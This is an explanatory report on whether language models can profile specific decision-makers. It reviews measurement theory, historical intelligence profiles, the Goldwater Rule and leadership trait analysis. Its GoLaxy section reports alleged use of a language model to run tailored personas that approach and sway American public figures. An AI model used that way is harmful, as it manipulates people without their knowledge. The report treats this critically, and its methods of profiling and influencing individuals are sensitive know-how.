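# Can language models build usable psychological profiles of specific decision-makers? The evidence and how to test it

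## What a remote psychological profile is and what would make it usable

A remote psychological profile describes a person's character, beliefs or habits of mind and is written by someone who has never examined or interviewed that person. Intelligence services have prepared such profiles of foreign leaders since the Second World War, and psychiatrists, political scientists and journalists write them too. *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* (Dekleva, 2018) lists their sources as the subject's published writings, speeches, interviews, video and social media activity, along with accounts from colleagues, former employees and defectors. Profilers now favour traits over diagnoses, since most of the leaders they study have no mental illness. American psychiatrists have a further reason for caution, because their professional association's Goldwater Rule forbids them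 to give psychiatric opinions on public figures they have not examined.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now produce such a document in seconds. Whether it is any good depends on what it is for. Suppose an analyst has to brief a delegation on another country's fisheries minister, who must decide by spring whether to accept a cut in the national catch. Nobody in the delegation has met her. The analyst has forty speeches and a dozen interviews, and wants to know what the minister is like, what she will do, and what might persuade her to act differently.

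### Describing, predicting and influencing

Makers and buyers of profiles often treat those as one question. Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), wanted assessments to be "actionable", according to *In Memoriam*, Tsao's (2021) tribute to him and another CIA psychiatrist. He meant that readers should be able to use them to anticipate a leader's behaviour and choose a negotiating approach. On that view, a sound portrait of the leader yields a forecast and the forecast yields a strategy, but each step needs its own evidence.

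American election campaigns, which have more data and more frequent feedback than any leadership analyst, keep the matters apart. As Nickerson and Rogers (2014) explain in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, a campaign can hold separate scores for each voter: a support score for political preference, a behaviour score for the chance of turning out or donating, and a responsiveness score for the likely reaction to campaign contact. The scores come from different data. Campaigns estimate support from survey answers and behaviour from past behaviour and demographics, but for responsiveness they run randomised experiments, and Nickerson and Rogers call it difficult to predict which types of people will respond to a given message. (The parallel is loose, since a preference for a candidate is not a personality. The separation carries over all the same.)

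As a description, a profile of the fisheries minister is accurate if it agrees with some trustworthy outside measure of her. But accuracy alone is easy to achieve. An analyst who wrote "ambitious, and dislikes public criticism" would be right about almost any minister, and so would tell the delegation nothing useful. The profile has to do better than an easy-to-produce baseline, such as the average profile of politicians in her party.

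An accurate and distinctive description of a leader may still fail to predict what she does. Greenstein (1967) noted in *The Impact of Personality on Politics* that political actors have personalities but are also role-players and "creatures of situation". A minister whose party holds every fishing port on the coast will probably resist a catch cut whatever her temperament. Many scholars of international relations go further and argue that the international system, domestic politics and institutions outweigh any influence individual leaders have, a view that Byman and Pollack (2001) dispute. Post (1979) granted in *Personality Profiles In Support Of The Camp David Summit* that most leadership decisions have several causes, but held that the drive to act is strongest where a leader's psychological and political needs coincide. He thought personality mattered most in unstructured negotiations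 between leaders from different cultures.

If Post was right, a profile's value depends on the decision as well as on the profile's quality. When the cabinet has already fixed a minister's negotiating instructions, the analyst should read the cabinet minutes, but the minister's temperament can matter more when she will settle the final figure herself. A fair test of prediction therefore measures whether the profile improves on predictions from party, office and past record, for decisions that another person in the same post might have made differently. Good forecasts alone don't prove psychological insight, because an analyst can forecast a legislator's votes very well from party membership without knowing anything about the legislator as a person.

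Influence is different again, because it is the difference between two outcomes, only one of which ever happens. Suppose two ministers each have a 30 percent chance of accepting the cut. If the offer opens with compensation for boat owners, the chance rises to 60 percent for one of them and stays at 30 for the other. A perfect forecast of their behavior under ordinary conditions would give both ministers the same number. The delegation wants to know which minister the compensation would sway, and past decisions won't show this unless somebody varied the approach and recorded the response. Campaigns can do that across thousands of voters, but nobody can do it with one head of government who will face the decision once.

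Successful persuasion also doesn't show that the profile was right, because a strong argument may persuade nearly everyone. To test whether knowledge of the particular person helped, an experimenter has to compare a plan built on that person's profile with one built on someone else's, a control known as a shuffled profile. If both plans work equally well, the persuasion came from the argument rather than from knowledge of the person.

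A usable profile helps a user describe, predict or influence the person better than easily available information alone would, and it can help with any one of these tasks without helping with the others. Dekleva calls inclusion in the president's daily intelligence brief the "gold standard" for a profile in the US government, but this measures what officials chose to read, not whether it helped them. He also concedes that nobody had tested Post's methods, or similar ones, with rigorous outcome measures.

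### Scores and what to check them against

Researchers can test a description only if it is specific enough to be wrong. Most use the Big Five, the standard model of personality, which scores each person on five continuous scales. Openness is appetite for new ideas and experiences; conscientiousness is orderliness and persistence; extraversion is sociability and energy; agreeableness is warmth and willingness to cooperate; neuroticism is proneness to worry and unstable mood. Scores are relative, so a fisheries minister who is low in agreeableness scores below most people in some comparison group, and the choice of group matters. Dekleva warns that psychologists developed many of their tests on white, Western, male populations, and that there may be no norms for a leader from elsewhere.

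The scores come from questionnaires. In a self-report, the minister would agree or disagree with statements about herself, such as "I worry a lot". In a rating by others, her colleagues, outside experts or voters would respond to the same statements about her. Either may serve as the criterion, the outside measure against which a researcher checks a profile. A test of description might use ratings by civil servants who have worked with her for years, while a test of prediction would use her later decisions.

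Both kinds of questionnaire have problems when the subject is a politician. Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025), in *Measuring Politicians’ Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis*, point out that politicians seldom answer surveys, that researchers shorten the questionnaires to suit busy people, and that politicians tend to give flattering answers about themselves. They treat a politician's self-report as another public statement. Ratings by others avoid this self-flattery, but they are influenced by the raters' own politics and based on only partial knowledge of the person.

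Researchers usually express the match between a profile and its criterion as a correlation, written *r*, a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures move together. Its square is the share of variance they have in common, so *r* = .5 means they share a quarter. If both measures follow a bell curve and correlate at .5, the profile will put two randomly chosen ministers in the right order about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. That is useful for screening hundreds of people but rather weak support for a confident claim about one. A correlation is also unaffected by constant errors, so a method that rated every minister ten points too neurotic could still correlate perfectly with the criterion.

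The natural benchmark for a high value is how well people who know each other judge one another. Self-reports and reports by others typically correlate at .30 to .55, according to *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality*, and psychologists still argue over which is closer to the truth when they differ. A remote profile that correlated at .4 with a self-report would fall within the range for acquaintances. Raters agree more about visible traits such as extraversion, according to *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence*, so a single average over all five scales can hide a profile that is good on one and poor on the rest. *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?* reports accuracy both for single raters and for the average of several, because averaging cancels individual errors and may overstate agreement.

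Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scorings of the same person agree. The minister's assertiveness score is reliable if two analysts read her forty speeches separately and arrive at similar figures. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. Her score is valid if it reflects her assertiveness rather than, say, her speechwriter's taste. Scores are often reliable without being valid. For example, two analysts who scored assertiveness by counting exclamation marks would agree perfectly, even if the count had little to do with how assertive she is.

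A measure's reliability limits its validity, however good the underlying idea. In the standard theory of test scores, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two scorings of the speeches agree at .5 and the criterion has a reliability of .8, the highest possible correlation is the square root of .4, or about .63.

### Reading a person through a lens

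The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the middle of the twentieth century, describes how people infer something they cannot see, such as a personality, from things they can, such as speeches. The judge combines a set of visible cues, each connected more or less loosely with the hidden thing, into a judgement. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives a medical example, in which physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each patient would live. The slides supplied the cues, and the actual months of survival were the criterion. The correlation between estimates and survival is called achievement.

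In the conventional mathematical version, which *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* sets out, the criterion and the judgement are each a weighted sum of the same cues:

criterion = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + error

judgement = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + error

The *b* weights express how informative each cue is, which is its validity. The *w* weights express how much the judge uses each cue. If the two error terms are unrelated, achievement is the product of three numbers: how well the cues, optimally weighted, track the criterion; how closely the judge's weights match the best ones; and how consistently the judge applies them. If these are .6, .8 and .9, achievement is about .43. Perfect weights and perfect consistency would raise it only to .6, the limit set by the cues.

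Birkenmaier and Lechner adapt the model to politicians by adding a second source for the cues. What a politician says in public comes partly from disposition and partly from strategic self-presentation, the deliberate display of some traits and suppression of others to win votes. A fisheries minister who declares that she will never back down may be stubborn, or she may be a conciliatory person trying to win an autumn election. Birkenmaier and Lechner state that nobody can determine the share of each source in a given cue. This doesn't harm their own project, because they want to reproduce the public's impression, and the public sees the same cues. It is a problem for an analyst who wants to know the politician's actual disposition, and more speeches may not solve it if they all come from the same office.

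Cues are ambiguous even when nothing is staged, because an act can reflect any of several traits, each of which can also show in many other acts. Interpretations also vary with the observer, as when supporters call a remark bold and opponents call it reckless. Birkenmaier and Lechner distinguish strong cues, in which the speaker openly claims a trait, from weak ones, which leave more to interpretation. A strong cue leaves little doubt about which trait the speaker wants credit for, but it is also the easiest kind to script.

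Still, a public persona may be worth knowing for its own sake. If a minister has spent a year promising never to back down, backing down will hurt her politically, even if she isn't stubborn by nature. A profile can therefore be wrong about the private person but still predict the decision correctly, which is one more reason to score description and prediction separately.

### What a language model adds

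A language model's most obvious contribution is reading at scale. Researchers have scored leaders' speech by fixed rules for decades (leadership trait analysis, for instance, derives seven traits from a leader's word choices), and others have coded texts by hand. A language model can apply instructions written in ordinary prose to every recorded sentence of a leader's career. Birkenmaier and Lechner think hand coding is probably still the most valid approach to a case study but needlessly laborious for large numbers of politicians. Even a profile of one fisheries minister requires scoring many politicians, because trait scores are relative. To say that she is unusually assertive, the analyst needs the same scores for a few hundred other ministers, which is more than a small office will ever code by hand. A model can also easily score the same speeches twenty times, so the analyst can check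 how reliable the scores are.

Post complained in 1979 that officials asked for "instant magic" whenever a government changed hands. The CIA has since built a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. According to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), the agency's chief technology officer praised how cheaply and quickly it went into service. Lower cost changes who can have a profile and of whom, but it doesn't affect the profile's accuracy. In the terms of the lens model, a language model may weigh cues better than a tired analyst and will probably apply its weights more consistently, but it cannot extract information that the speeches don't contain.

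However, the model can also draw on the text it was trained on, which for any famous politician will include biographies, news reports, hostile columns and quite possibly earlier psychological profiles. Asked about such a person, it may repeat what others have written and infer nothing from the speeches it was given, which is known as training-data recall. The result can still be useful, since a competent summary of received opinion can be accurate, but recall is a serious problem for anyone testing the method. Success with a world-famous president may reflect only the president's fame, and a model asked to "predict" an old decision may have been trained on text that reports the outcome. The analyst's minister has been in office for a year and hardly anyone has written about her, so the model has little to go on except the forty speeches and the dozen interviews.

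## Case records: profiles made by intelligence services and companies

Human profilers have often had to work from thin material too. In the spring of 1943, William Donovan, head of the US wartime intelligence agency, the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer for a study of Adolf Hitler and his hold on the German people, according to the French history website PHDN. Donovan also wanted to know what Hitler might do if the war went against him. Langer's team interviewed everyone they could find who had met Hitler and collected more than 11,000 pages of material, according to the CIA's *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler by Walter Langer*.

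Even so, Langer, in *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler*, called the evidence "extremely scant and spotty". He filled the gaps with what he knew of similar patients, which he conceded was scientifically unsatisfactory. In practice, he assigned Hitler to a clinical type and then assumed that Hitler had the type's other features. For instance, Hitler liked buildings with enormous columns, and Langer interpreted the columns as phallic symbols that compensated for impotence. Langer also attributed a sexual perversion to Hitler. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, that claim came from one of Langer's colleagues, who said it "just came to me out of my clinical experience".

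Some of the informants were also poor sources. One was Hitler's nephew William Patrick, who had tried to live off the family name in Germany and later lectured against his uncle in America. His OSS interrogators described him as a young man "who has not amounted to much", according to a 1979 essay in The New York Review of Books. The essay's author thought Langer's analysis "particularly ludicrous". The OSS psychologists were very interested in a rumour that Hitler had a Jewish grandfather. Their only evidence was émigré gossip, and a biographer later showed that no such grandfather existed.

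Langer's last chapter is easier to judge because it contains forecasts. He listed eight ways Hitler's career might end and said how likely he thought each was. He called suicide "the most plausible outcome" and death in battle "a real possibility", and he considered assassination and insanity possible. He thought a natural death unlikely, flight to a neutral country extremely unlikely, and the chance that German officers would depose Hitler and sue for peace "rather remote". He considered capture the least likely outcome.

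The study owes its reputation to its prediction of Hitler's suicide. He shot himself in his Berlin bunker on 30 April 1945. Time's *The Two Hitlers* reported that when the study came out as a book in 1972, the historian Robert Waite credited Langer's psychoanalytic technique with predictions of "uncanny accuracy". The reviewer in The New York Review of Books was less impressed, because his ninth-grade Latin teacher had made the same prediction in class at about the same time, with fewer qualifications. The journalist Dorothy Thompson had also made it several times in her newspaper column. Hitler had repeatedly announced that he would die before he surrendered, and Langer cited his threats of suicide as evidence. A newspaper reader could therefore have made the same prediction without psychoanalysis.

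Langer's forecasts of the surrounding details were less accurate. In July 1944 German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the government, which is close to the event Langer had called remote. Langer expected Hitler to retreat to his mountain house above Berchtesgaden, but Hitler stayed in Berlin. He also expected Hitler to stage the most dramatic death he could, one that might fix the Hitler legend in German minds for generations, but Hitler died in a closed room and his aides burned the body. Langer was right that Hitler would appear in public less and less. His closing forecast was that Hitler would choose whatever course seemed to him "the surest road to immortality", which nobody can mark right or wrong.

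The psychologist Henry Murray wrote a parallel report for the OSS with a similar list of possible endings for Hitler. According to Business Insider's *Here's what US intelligence thought could happen to Hitler in 1943*, he also put capture last. The two reports are not independent, because the title page of Langer's study lists Murray as a collaborator.

### Sadat and Begin at Camp David

Profilers' favourite success is the September 1978 summit at Camp David, the presidential retreat where Jimmy Carter spent thirteen days brokering an agreement between President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel. Carter had asked the CIA to brief him in depth on the two men's personalities, and afterwards he said he "wouldn't change a word" of the profiles. Thirty-five years later he told an audience in Atlanta that the agency's documents had helped him prepare, according to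 Associated Press' *CIA declassifies documents on Egypt, Israel and Camp David Accords* (2013).

Post, whose centre at the CIA wrote the psychological studies, described his staff's methods in 1979. They read secret reporting, biographies and press profiles, but they most valued interviews with people who had dealt with the leader in person. For Sadat these included veterans of Henry Kissinger's shuttle diplomacy. Few American officials knew Begin, so the staff began with his two volumes of memoirs, which show him arguing with his Soviet jailers over details of the Soviet legal code. The American ambassador's observations came later. The profiles were remote only in the sense that the profilers had not examined either man themselves. They had talked at length to people who had met at least one of them. This gave them more to work with than the fisheries analyst has, and much more than a language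 model gets from a folder of speeches.

The profiles described Sadat as a grand strategist who hated detail, and Begin as precise, legalistic and increasingly rigid. Post's staff concluded that Sadat would give way on tactics if he believed his larger goals were safe. By the summer of 1978 they were writing of his "Nobel Prize complex", a preoccupation with his place in history that a negotiator could use. But they had learned much of this from negotiators. Kissinger had been getting past technical deadlocks by appealing to Sadat's long-range goals well before Post's staff wrote about it. The study usefully passed one negotiator's experience on to the next, but a good handover memo might have done the same.

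As forecasts the papers are harder to admire. The study of April 1977 did note that Sadat made bold moves over his advisers' objections, and seven months later he went to Jerusalem to address the Israeli parliament. That deserves some credit, although a man who had launched a surprise war in 1973 had already shown the trait. (A shorter biographical profile in CIA's *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords* (2013) also credits him with dramatic decisions, but it mentions peace talks with Israel already under way, so it probably dates from after the trip.)

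The CIA released its July 1977 biographical profile of Begin in the same collection. Much of it is about his government's economic programme, and on foreign policy it mostly repeats positions he had announced himself. According to the profile, he opposed leaving the West Bank and Gaza but might make minor concessions in the Sinai, the Egyptian peninsula that Israel had captured in 1967. He went on to concede little in the West Bank and Gaza, but in the 1979 treaty he agreed to hand back all of the Sinai. Post's centre had left open whether a man who had spent his life in opposition could compromise at all.

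Matthew Penney, a CIA historian, writes that the agency's analysts did not expect a settlement. They thought Sadat and Begin would leave with statements that each could later cite in his own defence. So the agency misjudged what the two men would do together, even though its descriptions of them had completely satisfied the president. Penney gives most of the credit for the negotiations to Carter's commitment. A CIA estimate from February 1977 also gives a reason for Sadat's flexibility unrelated to his temperament: he needed progress with Israel to calm his army and distract Egyptians from a failing economy.

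If the profiles changed anything, it was probably how Carter ran the talks. At a CIA dinner that spring, a senior official had argued that the two leaders were too different ever to be in the same room, and the centre's last paper included recommendations for handling them. Penney reads the documents as showing that Carter negotiated with each leader separately. Carter may have been following the profilers' advice, or he may equally have done what any mediator would do with two governments that distrusted each other.

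Post attributed the success of the talks to the special circumstances of Camp David, which he said had temporarily narrowed the differences between Begin and Sadat. If the talks had collapsed, he could have used the same differences to explain the failure.

### Saddam Hussein and the war over Kuwait

Post had left the CIA by the time Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so he could profile Saddam Hussein in public, and he testified to Congress on the subject that year, according to Washingtonian's *The Mind of a Leader*. He later edited *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* (Post, 2003) for other practitioners, and its subtitle mentions the profile. Post mainly argued that Saddam was a calculating politician, not the madman portrayed in headlines. In his view, Saddam put his own survival first and had reversed course before when it suited him, so he might give up Kuwait if he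 saw a way to keep his power and reputation. He would be most dangerous if cornered.

Saddam let the United Nations deadline of 15 January 1991 pass, sat through more than five weeks of bombing, and ordered a withdrawal only after the ground attack had begun. It is hard to say whether this counts against Post's forecast, because withdrawing in time would have shown that Saddam saw a way out, and staying presumably meant he saw none. The forecast would have been testable only if someone had written down beforehand which offers counted as a way out. Post's correction of the "madman" label has held up better, since Saddam held on to power for another twelve years. The label matters because a government that believes its opponent is irrational will not bother with threats or inducements.

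The same difficulty arose before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Post told the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, that Saddam was unlikely to lend weapons of mass destruction to terrorists unless his survival was at stake, because lending them meant losing control. This seems to be an argument against an invasion, which would threaten his survival, but Post resisted that conclusion. He said a nuclear weapon would make Saddam's threats more powerful and feed his ambition to dominate the region, which is an argument for acting early. The same reading of Saddam's character was thus compatible with opposite policies. The newspaper's writer remarked that a year of public debate had already made these arguments familiar, and wondered how much psychoanalysis had added. Post's forecast was never tested, because inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion for Saddam to have lent.

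In Brookings' *Jerrold Post, one of the CIA's truly great innovators*, a former colleague who worked with Post on both cases wrote that Post's insights "directly impacted" the president. This is insider testimony, but it comes from an obituary tribute, and insights can affect a president without improving his decisions.

### The profile of Aristide

On 20 October 1993 Brian Latell, the CIA's national intelligence officer for Latin America, gave senators a psychological profile of Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the elected president of Haiti. The Haitian army had overthrown Aristide two years earlier, and the Clinton administration was trying to restore him. Latell spoke in a Capitol room secured against eavesdropping, but attendees leaked much of what he said within a day. The New York Review of Books pieced the leaks together. News organisations reported that Aristide had visited a psychiatric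 hospital in Canada in 1980, that he had taken lithium and the antipsychotic Haldol, and that as a priest he had organised a violent gang. By one account, Latell predicted that Aristide would "rule with violence" if he returned. Senator Jesse Helms, who had requested the briefing, told the Senate that the CIA agreed with him that Aristide was a psychopath.

A reporter can check an alleged hospital visit, unlike a claim about Hitler's unconscious. Aristide denied the hospital visit, the drugs and even having been in Canada that year. The Miami Herald investigated the story and proved it false, according to Sojourners' *Still Fighting for Democracy in Haiti* (1994), an article that took Aristide's side.

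The profile was partly right. The New York Review of Books points out that Aristide's followers had known for years that he suffered from depressions. He had a severe one in 1988, after attackers with machetes killed parishioners in front of him, and the magazine's writer thought it a "not altogether inappropriate response". His admirers took such collapses as proof that he shared the suffering of the poor, while people in Washington took them as evidence of instability.

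Much of the problem came from the sources. After the coup, the officers who had overthrown Aristide reportedly showed American diplomats bottles of prescription drugs that they claimed to have found in his bedroom. A report in the British newspaper The Independent, reproduced on canada-haiti.ca, traced the wilder descriptions to a Canadian who did public relations for the coup's leader. The New York Times found that the CIA had paid key members of the military regime for information until at least 1991. A former CIA officer instead told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the file was a typical long-distance assessment, made from public material and containing nothing new. In either case, the analysts lacked sources like the diplomats who had negotiated with Sadat and had no reason to discredit him.

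DeConcini (1993), the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, defended the agency in *Selective Leaks of Classified Information on Haiti*. He called some of its conclusions debatable but said his committee had found no fabrication or deliberate distortion, and he blamed the leakers for releasing only one side of the evidence. He may well have been right about the analysts' good faith, but honest analysts can still pass on claims from a hostile source.

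The profile gave Republicans a rationale for trying to limit American support for Aristide, according to one of the articles that DeConcini placed in the Senate record. Latell's prediction, as reported, is hard to score because it had no date and no threshold for how much violence would count. A critic can point out that Aristide, whom American troops restored in October 1994, handed over power to an elected successor in February 1996. A defender can point out that his second presidency ended in an armed revolt in 2004, amid accusations that his supporters had used gangs against opponents.

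### The Goldwater Rule

The American Psychiatric Association had already tried to stop its members from publicly profiling people they had not examined. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, and some of them diagnosed him without having met him. Goldwater lost the election, sued the magazine for libel and won. In 1973 the Association adopted the Goldwater Rule, which lets members explain psychiatric matters to the public in general terms but allows them to give an opinion on a particular public figure only if they have examined the person and have permission to speak.

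Defenders of the rule argue that an examination supplies facts that television does not, and that the *Fact* replies showed how easily a psychiatrist's politics can be mistaken for a diagnosis. They also argue that a diagnosis can ruin a person who never consented to be a patient, and that psychiatrists who diagnose people on air may frighten real patients away.

Critics answer that interviews are overrated. A practised politician can charm an examiner for an hour more easily than fake thirty years of public conduct, and former colleagues may know more than any interview would reveal. Some add that psychiatrists have a duty to warn the public about a dangerous leader, and that the rule silences the people best qualified to speak while commentators say what they like. This argument intensified during Donald Trump's first presidency, when The Village Voice's *Before the 'Goldwater Rule' and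 Trump* cited Langer as a precedent. The association kept the rule, and in 2017 it clarified that the rule covers any professional opinion about a person's behaviour or speech, not only a formal diagnosis.

The cases partly support each side on accuracy. Everyone who negotiated with Sadat learned that he hated detail, without having to examine him. The diagnostic claims fared much worse. The claim that Hitler had a perversion came from a clinician's intuition, and the evidence that Aristide had manic depression came at least partly from his enemies. These cases seem to support the 1973 ban on diagnosis. The wider wording of 2017 is hard to justify by accuracy alone, although the argument from consent does not depend on accuracy.

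The rule has never fitted government work well, because it is meant to restrain public statements and most intelligence profiles are secret. It also binds only the association's members, so it could not have stopped Helms, who was not a psychiatrist, and it does not apply to political scientists or to companies that sell language models.

### Simulated leaders and the GoLaxy files

The CIA had spent two years developing a chatbot that simulates foreign leaders when The New York Times described it in January 2025, in an article republished by The Star. According to the article, teams of analysts use spies' reports and public information to build profiles that can predict leaders' behaviour, and the chatbot now helps with that work. The article gives no accuracy figure and no example of a prediction that came true. It is mainly about the CIA's effort to make it easier for technology firms to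 sell to the agency. One official said the CIA had declassified some material so that companies would understand its problems and could compete for contracts. Because the CIA wants to attract these companies, it has good reason to advertise a success but little reason to publish error rates.

The chatbot's format raises a problem that paper profiles handled better. Post's centre could write that it did not know whether Begin would be able to compromise. A simulated prime minister will normally answer the question, and fluently, whether or not anything in the underlying material bears on it. The CIA may have built in some warning for such cases, but the public account mentions none. (How closely simulated decision-makers match real ones is a matter for experiments.)

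GoLaxy, a little-known company in Beijing, appears to have wanted profiles so it could influence people. In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a national security adviser at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of what looked like the company's internal documents, all in Chinese. He first read them by pasting passages into a language model, then took them to Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist at Vanderbilt, who was sceptical at first. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes these events, and Goldstein and Benson have since made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

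According to The Record, the documents list dossiers on 2,000 American public figures, at least 117 Republican members of Congress and thousands of right-wing influencers. According to the documents, the company collects millions of social media posts, uses them to build psychological profiles, and then uses a language model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek to run personas, which are invented online identities that look and talk like real people. Each persona is meant to suit the person it approaches and adapt during the conversation. Benson found that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had founded the company, which according to the documents has ties to military and civilian intelligence. The documents also describe operations already under way in Hong Kong and Taiwan. It is less clear whether any took place in the United States.

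GoLaxy denied all the allegations when The New York Times asked for comment, and did not reply to The Record. While the Times was waiting for an answer, Goldstein saw pages disappear from the company's website, including a whole section on government relationships. The deletions look suspicious, though a firm with nothing to hide might also remove pages before a hostile article.

Taken at face value, the files are evidence of intent and data collection. A dossier may be anything from a name and a photograph to a full psychological portrait, and slide decks tend to describe a company's hopes as well as its work. The Record reports no check of any profile against the person it described and no measured change in anyone's opinions or votes. Persuasion experiments can test whether tailoring a message to its target makes it more persuasive.

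### Counting the misses

Nearly all public information about these cases is selective. Post told The GW Hatchet (2003), a student newspaper, that almost all his work was secret. Camp David, which he considered the high point of his career, is one of the few studies he could discuss. Penney acknowledges that the CIA decided what to leave out of the Camp David release. Public accounts of failures come from less reliable sources. The agency's profile of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh reportedly exaggerated his Marxism and underrated his nationalism, a serious mistake if American officials relied on it. But the profile remains classified, and Mother Jones took the story from a 1994 article, whose source was a retired Marine who said he had seen the profile.

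An office with no skill can appear to have a perfect record if its staff choose which cases to disclose. Suppose it writes 300 profiles over twenty years, each with one bold forecast that has a 5 percent chance of coming true by luck. About fifteen forecasts will come true. If retired staff may discuss only three cases and choose them from those fifteen, the public will see only successes.

Hindsight can make a vague forecast look accurate. In a footnote to his 1979 article, Post joked about his centre's unlucky effect on its subjects. He recalled a study of the Bolivian president René Barrientos, which concluded that Barrientos's need to prove himself as a man would make him "burn himself out before his time". Shortly afterwards Barrientos flew his helicopter into a power line and died. The forecast was so vague that a stroke, a coup, a scandal or an early retirement would have fitted it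 just as well.

Praise from the reader has a similar weakness. The CIA's profile of Sadat includes the observation that he wanted history to remember him for improving the lives of ordinary Egyptians, which must be true of most Egyptian presidents. It also warns that he spoke good English but did not always catch nuances or follow complex reasoning, which is specific and would change how a negotiator talked to him. When Carter said he wouldn't change a word, he endorsed both observations. Nobody gave him a profile of another president to test whether he would have approved of that too.

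Camp David also has no comparison case in which Carter had the same political briefings and thirteen days but no personality profiles. A large set of old profiles could supply part of that comparison. Post's centre produced dated studies for years, and an auditor with the right clearance could pull out every forecast, hide the outcomes from a panel of country specialists, and see whether the profilers had done better than people who knew only the politics. This would test the profilers' predictions, including the failed ones, but reveal little about influence.

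## Validation studies of leadership trait analysis and related speech coding

Auditing old profiles would involve a lot of argument about what the profilers meant. Scoring a leader's speech by fixed rules avoids this because it produces numbers that anyone with the transcripts can recalculate. The best-known such method is leadership trait analysis (LTA), which the political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed from the 1970s onwards. It assumes that how leaders talk reflects how they think, and that how they think affects what they do. Researchers have often tested whether the scores can be reproduced, but much less often whether this assumption holds.

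### From words to a score

LTA covers seven traits, each with its own speech markers, which the table gives in simplified form. The last column describes how high scorers tend to behave, and is based on *Profiling Far‐Right Populist Women Leaders* (Müller and Ehrnst, 2026), a recent application of the method.

| Trait | What the coder counts | What a high score is supposed to mean |
|---|---|---|
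| Belief in ability to control events | Verbs for action by the leader or the leader's own group | Takes the initiative and delegates little |
| Need for power | Verbs for attempts to control, influence or impress others | Pursues advantage with little regard for others |
| Conceptual complexity | Words such as "possibility" against words such as "certainly" | Looks at a situation from several sides and takes advice |
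| Self-confidence | Uses of "I", "me" and "my" in which the speaker acts, has authority or receives praise | Seldom questions own views and explains away awkward facts |
| Task focus | Words about getting work done against words about feelings and relationships | Puts the problem ahead of harmony in the group |
| Distrust of others | Mentions of outsiders that express doubt or suspicion | Suspects other people's motives, above all opponents' |
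| In-group bias | Mentions of the leader's own group that praise it or stress its strength | Guards the group's independence and blames outsiders |

Suppose the fisheries minister gives a long interview about the catch. A coder who is scoring conceptual complexity finds 30 words that mark complex thinking, such as "approximately" and "possibility", and 20 that mark its opposite, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". Her score is the complex share of the total:

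30 ÷ (30 + 20) = 0.60

The coder repeats this for many more answers and averages the results. Hermann asks for at least fifty answers of 100 words or more, covering different topics, audiences and periods of the leader's time in office. She prefers unscripted answers because the leader has less time to craft a persona and no speechwriter to help.

Fifty markers is a small sample. If the markers were independent draws, the standard error of the minister's score would be √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 0.07, so her long-run share could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.46 to 0.74. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take about 600 markers. But the markers aren't independent, because someone who says "absolutely" once in an answer is likely to say it again, so the real error is probably larger.

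In LTA, whether the minister's complexity score of 0.60 is high depends heavily on which group of leaders the analyst compares it with. Among the heads of state in Hermann's own reference group, complexity averaged 0.44 and anything above 0.56 counted as high, so the minister would be an unusually subtle thinker. A later group of 110 world leaders, scored by software, averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of only 0.04. That would put the minister more than one standard deviation below the mean, which suggests unusually black-and-white thinking. Müller and Ehrnst used a third group, of 284 leaders, and their figures imply an average of about 0.59, which would make the minister's score ordinary.

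Some of this comes from the switch from human coders to software, and some from differences in who is in each group. An analyst can avoid the worst of it by taking the score and the comparison from the same version of the same program. But the make-up of the 284-leader group is not public, as Müller and Ehrnst point out, and it may include populists like those they compared with it.

*Psychological Characteristics of Leaders* (PsyCL; Schafer and Lambert, 2022) is a more open alternative. The dataset covers more than 54 million words of leaders' speech and gives the raw counts behind each score, speech by speech, for LTA and a related method, operational code analysis. Anyone can therefore choose and name the leaders in a comparison group. Schafer and Lambert warn that many single speeches are too short to yield meaningful scores, and they recommend adding up the counts from several speeches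 before calculating scores.

That advice matters because short speeches can distort an average. If 30 of the 50 complexity markers in one of the minister's speeches are complex, and so are all three markers in a short toast at a harbour festival, averaging the two scores gives 0.80, while pooling the counts gives 0.62. Müller and Ehrnst averaged speech by speech, so short speeches counted as much as long ones.

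### Do the scores repeat?

Trained coders agree well with one another. Hermann reported agreement between .78 and 1.00 across a series of studies, and she would not use a new coder's profiles until that coder's results matched her own at .90 or better. The .90 figure is partly a product of the training, since people who have learned to code like Hermann will also code like one another. Still, it shows that her rules are clear enough to teach, unlike Langer's clinical intuitions about Hitler.

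Most current work automates the counting with Profiler Plus, a program from Social Science Automation that checks a text against stored dictionaries of words and phrases. It gives the same text the same score every time, which eliminates disagreement between coders, but it can still make mistakes. If a dictionary lists "certainly" as a mark of simple thinking, the program may also count it in "certainly a complicated question", and it will repeat the error in every transcript that uses the word this way.

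Human coders and the program don't seem to count quite the same things. Hermann's older reference group, which dates largely from the years of hand coding, has a much lower average for complexity than the software-scored groups. The two methods might still rank leaders in the same order, which matters more for LTA than the raw scores. A researcher could test this by applying both methods to the same transcripts and correlating the scores for each trait separately. Agreement on complexity, which depends mostly on single words, would not guarantee agreement on distrust, which requires a coder to judge the attitude a sentence expresses.

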